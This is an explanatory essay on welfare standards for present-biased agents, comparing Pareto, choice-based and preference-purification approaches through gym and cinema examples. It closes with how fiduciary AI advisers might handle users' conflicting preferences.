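O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that economists have not agreed on a welfare standard. They advise researchers to state which standard they use and to check whether others lead to the same conclusion. They expect long-run utility to be accepted as the best single standard because it often agrees with the Pareto standard, which makes weaker assumptions.

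### Outcomes that the agent prefers on every day

The Pareto standard treats the agent on each day as a separate person. One outcome is better than another if the agent prefers it on at least one day and never prefers the other. Economists usually assume that on each day the agent cares only about that day and later ones.

By this standard, joining the gym and going home is worse than never joining. On day 0 the agent prefers never joining, and on later days it is indifferent because the fee is in the past. So we can condemn the wasted membership without deciding which day's weights are right. Once the agent has joined, though, the standard cannot rank exercising against going home, because the agent favours exercise on days 0 and 2 but not on day 1.

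O'Donoghue and Rabin object that the standard is too demanding, since it cannot rank two outcomes if the agent's preference differs on even one day, however strongly the agent prefers one of them on nearly all the others. It can also fail to rule out behaviour that no agent would want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that saving everything to consume on the last day always meets the standard, even for an agent without present bias. Any other plan would leave the agent with less on the last day, when it no longer cares about earlier days. We could avoid this by letting each day's ranking cover the past as well, but then we would need to decide how much weight to give the past.

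### Overruling no choices

Bernheim and Rangel base their own standard on choices, without making claims about underlying preferences. They count x as better than y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. They prove that any other standard that never overrules a choice ranks fewer outcomes.

To apply the standard, we have to decide when two choices are between the same things. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as a circumstance, like the order of items on a menu, so exercise is the same good whether the agent chooses it the day before or at the gym. They accept that the agent's choices then give conflicting guidance. Treating "exercise, chosen the day before" and "exercise, chosen at the gym" as different goods would remove the inconsistency, but they argue that it would also make the agent's choices useless as guidance. A doctor choosing for a patient would be choosing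 between "treatment, chosen by the doctor" and "no treatment, chosen by the doctor", which the patient has never faced.

The resulting standard ranks very little when delays are long. For agents that have quasi-hyperbolic weights and foresee their own choices, and for utilities that are never negative, Bernheim and Rangel show that plan x is better than plan y exactly when

x(0) + βδ·x(1) + (βδ)²·x(2) + … > y(0) + βδ·y(1) + βδ²·y(2) + …

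Here x(t) and y(t) are the utilities that the plans yield after t periods. The left side applies β again for every period of delay, while the right side applies it only once. With β = 0.9 and δ = 1, a reward 49 weeks away has to be about 175 times as large as a reward today for the standard to count it as better. The required ratio is this large because a sophisticated agent can end up choosing the small reward. In the earlier example of a growing reward, such an agent took 1 in the first week when it could have had 100 in the fiftieth.

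A naive agent joins the gym and then goes home, although it could have stayed away. A standard that never overrules a choice therefore cannot rank staying away as better. Yet the agent did not want this outcome on day 0, and reached it only because it mispredicted what it would do.

Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by excluding some choices. Under their test, as summarised in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a choice is suspect if circumstances impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out a desired course of action. Joining on a false prediction arguably fails the part about processing information, and we can show the prediction was false by comparing the agent's forecasts with its attendance. If we exclude that choice, staying away counts as better than joining and going home.

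The part about carrying out a desired course of action is less helpful. At the gym, the agent wants to go home, and it does. We can say that something prevented it from doing what it wanted only if we have already sided with its preference on day 0. So this standard also leaves open whether the agent should have exercised.

### Siding with the agent at the gym

Someone might instead go by the agent's preferences at the moment it acts. Bernheim and Rangel mention the view that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. The same could be true of effort, since a person who plans a long session nine days ahead does not feel tired yet.

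Even choices made in advance can partly reflect how people feel when they choose. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

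People's later choices deserve more weight if being close to an event gives them better information about it, as may happen when they had underestimated how tedious a task would be. But the agent in the model knows all its utilities from the start and learns nothing at the gym. To defend its decision to go home, we have to say that effort matters more simply because it is happening now. We might compare this to caring more about people who are close to us, except that the one who loses the benefit is the same agent a day later, when it no longer has this reason to prefer going home.

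Deferring to the agent's preferences at the time it acts can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent foresees that it won't want to exercise on day 1, so on day 0 it signs a contract that forces it to. We can't respect both its decision to sign and its wish on day 1 to skip the exercise, since granting that wish would mean cancelling the contract.

### Whether a consistent agent lies underneath

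Some economists try to recover the preferences a person would have without errors of reasoning. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, say they want to make people better off, as judged by the people themselves. Infante and colleagues interpret that judgement as what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They argue that this approach assumes each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, behind a layer of faulty psychology.

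"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the assumption that a person who reasoned perfectly would choose the same thing however the options were presented. It imagines an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. It then imagines SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake and the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy them, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front because he feels drawn to it. His choices could therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do.

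The objection also applies to the gym example. An agent with perfect self-control would do whatever it judged best, but self-control would not help it choose whether to judge by its weights on day 0 or those on day 1.

One reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It avoids that doubtful psychology by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how the person reasons. But we can know that an agent's rankings on two days don't fit together without knowing which of them it should give up.

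Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as a household buying energy from one supplier when another offers exactly the same product for less. We can identify this mistake without deciding what the household should value. A naive agent's false prediction is a mistake of this kind, because we can check the prediction against what the agent does.

### The argument from a false prediction

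This suggests a way to justify intervening without first choosing between the agent's preferences:

1. A naive agent joins the gym because it predicts that it will exercise.
2. The prediction is false, and the agent would not join if it knew this.
3. Correcting a false belief that someone is acting on respects the preferences they already have.
4. So anyone who can correct the prediction is justified in doing so.

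The first premise follows from the definition of a naive agent. With real people, we need evidence of what they predicted, but we don't need to know why they were wrong. Someone who overestimates their free time can benefit from the same correction as someone who underestimates their present bias.

The second premise is true only in some cases. When only the ordinary session is on offer, it is true only if the benefit is between 27 and 32. In the saving example with logarithmic utility, learning the truth would not change how much the agent saves today.

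The third premise is the most attractive part of the argument because it relies on the agent's own ranking. On day 0, the agent values joining and going home at −1 and staying away at 0. We therefore don't have to call its discounting irrational or claim to know better than it does what it should want.

For the same reason, the argument does not justify making the agent join the gym and exercise. An agent that learns the truth stays away from the gym and gets 0, rather than the undiscounted total of 13 it would have had from joining and exercising. If it has already joined, the argument gives us no reason to stop it from going home, because by then it is no longer acting on a false prediction.

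Information can help more when the agent's false belief causes the delay. The agent that never finished the project with stages costing 4 and 12 always expected to finish the next day. It would rather finish today than in two days, so it would finish today if it knew that it would otherwise still be waiting in two days.

Restricting the agent's options requires a further premise. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman and Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own decisions, from limiting people's options, which risks bypassing their will. The agent's informed consent would address this concern. Once the agent knows it would skip the gym, it would pay on day 0 for a contract that forces it to go. Offering this contract along with the information still respects its preferences on day 0.

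An uninformed agent's consent counts for much less. A naive agent might sign the same contract for a free towel, because it expects the contract to make no difference. We could argue that it would have agreed if it had known the truth, but on day 1 the contract will still force it to act against its wishes. To justify that, we have to give its earlier preference authority over its later one, and the argument from false prediction does not establish that authority.

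Infante and colleagues contrast correcting mistakes with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may well be doing the child good, but the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake. Similarly, forcing an informed adult to exercise might be good for them, but whoever does it has to defend it as paternalism, not as correcting an error.

Ericson and Laibson note that many laws look paternalistic in this way, including compulsory pensions and limits on payday loans. Voters often seem to want such laws, but this may not mean that they consent to being constrained themselves. People predict other people's present bias better than their own, so voters may support the laws to control others. Ericson and Laibson leave open how much we can infer about welfare from the existence of these laws.

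### When the truth makes the agent worse off

For a task done once with an immediate cost, foresight never lowers long-run utility. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that the sophisticated agent's timing differs from the naive agent's only when the sophisticated agent acts earlier to avoid a harmful delay. It chooses to act earlier even though it exaggerates the immediate cost, so acting earlier must also be better without the exaggeration.

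When rewards are immediate, however, learning how it will behave can make a naive agent worse off. With one free cinema ticket and β = 1/2, the naive agent saw the film worth 8 and the sophisticated agent saw the one worth 3, so explaining to the naive agent how it will behave would reduce its payoff by 5 units. The agent would be worse off even by its own ranking in week 1, when it values the later film at 8/2 = 4, which is still more than 3. More generally, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when rewards are immediate, naive agents always do something that passes the Pareto test, while sophisticated agents may not.

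Telling the agent what it will do changes what it does. Suppose an adviser truthfully says in week 1 that the agent is on course to see the third film. If the agent remembers this in week 2, it uses its ticket then, so the forecast is wrong. An adviser who allows for this has to predict that the agent will go in week 2 if it waits, and that prediction gives the agent the same reason to go in week 1 that a sophisticated agent has.

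Foresight can still help when rewards are immediate if the agent would otherwise give in to a bad option later. In the earlier task with immediate rewards of 0, 5 and 1 and later costs of 1, 8 and 0, the naive agent ends up with −3, while the sophisticated agent foresees this outcome, acts early and ends up with −1. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that we cannot say in general which agent is better off when rewards are immediate.

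So correcting a false belief can respect an agent's preferences and still harm the agent. Someone who cares about honesty might correct it anyway, but could not claim that doing so always benefits the agent. A commitment can remove the conflict. If the adviser also offers to hold the ticket until week 4, the informed agent values the last film at 6.5 in week 1, accepts, and gets the film's full value of 13.

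Telling people about only part of their bias can hurt them. The person who foresaw 90% of their bias lost money by signing a gym contract with a fine too small to make them go. An adviser who offers commitments should therefore also check that they are strong enough to work.

### What an adviser can do

Real advisers seldom know people's utilities. Ada, Ben and Cleo are naive agents who behave alike for different reasons. Ada would benefit from exercise, Ben likes being a member but feels worse after exercising, and Cleo loves joining but dreads turning up. If they make no random errors, all three join and go home. An adviser has several options, which give them these long-run utilities:

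| The adviser | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| does whatever they ask at the time | −1 | 1 | −15 |
| warns them that they will go home if they join | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| warns them and offers a binding commitment to exercise | 13 | 1 | −1 |
| makes all of them join and exercise | 13 | −1 | −1 |

The warning keeps Ada and Cleo from joining and makes no difference to Ben, who was planning to go home anyway. The adviser only needs to predict behaviour to give the warning, and past attendance may be enough for that. The Pareto standard supports the warning here, and so does Bernheim and Rangel's standard if we exclude choices based on false predictions.

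Judged by long-run utility, the warning does too little for Ada. The offer of commitment gets her to the gym, and Ben can turn it down. But Cleo signs too, because on day 0 she gives full weight to the pleasure of joining and less to the dread that follows. An adviser who relies on long-run utility would want to keep Cleo from signing, but cannot tell her from Ada by watching them join and go home. Asking them how they feel about going to the gym might help.

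The same choices arise for AI systems that advise people or act for them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) consider systems whose operators owe users the kind of loyalty and care that a doctor owes a patient. They distinguish two legal models of loyalty, one in which the adviser follows the person's instructions and one in which it uses its judgement to serve the person's best interests. They favour the second because users cannot foresee everything a complex system might do, so their instructions are always incomplete.

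A naive user can also give conflicting instructions. They might ask an assistant at noon to block a video site that evening, then ask it at ten o'clock to unblock the site. An obedient assistant needs a rule for which request to follow. At noon, it could warn the user that they will probably change their mind, and ask whether they want the block to hold even then. If they say yes, the assistant has their informed consent to keep the block in place. It would still be overruling them at ten o'clock, so it should probably allow exceptions for emergencies and set an end time for the block.

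Benthall and Shekman think advisers may help correct inconsistent discounting. They suggest that a system could infer a person's utilities assuming one level of patience, then recommend actions using the same utilities and a higher discount factor, much as a financial adviser urges a client to think about retirement. This puts long-run utility into practice, but the advice depends heavily on the inferred utilities. If the system mistook Cleo for Ada, it would recommend that she join and exercise. Benthall and Shekman also warn that a discount factor fitted to someone's behaviour may reflect the fitting method more than what the person values.

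The law sometimes avoids this problem by defining a person's interests in advance. In the United States, many states require trustees to invest by the principles of modern portfolio theory, so a trustee does not have to infer how each beneficiary feels about risk and delay. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a law could set a similar standard for digital services. This would be simpler than inferring everyone's utilities, but it would ignore differences between people, so a rule that suited one person could harm another.

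An adviser may also profit from one of the conflicting preferences. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company on trial because its service turned out to be addictive. Its lawyers argue that the company acted in good faith because people's use of the service showed their interest in it. Benthall and Shekman think a court could find this reliance on use negligent if research on addiction and well-being had shown that use was a poor guide to users' interests. High use could come from people like Ben, who are doing what they planned, or from people like Ada, who meant to stop an hour ago. Asking users beforehand how long they intend to stay would help distinguish the two groups, but a company that earns money from every extra hour has little reason to ask.

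Naive people may turn down commitments that even a well-meaning adviser offers, because they see no need for them. Ericson and Laibson describe Laibson's proposed way around this, in which people choose an employer or another institution because others who chose it are satisfied, without knowing that its deadlines and savings plans are what helped them. A naive person could likewise choose an adviser because other clients are glad they took the advice, without believing that they themselves are present-biased. But satisfied clients are weaker evidence if the adviser has also influenced what they want.
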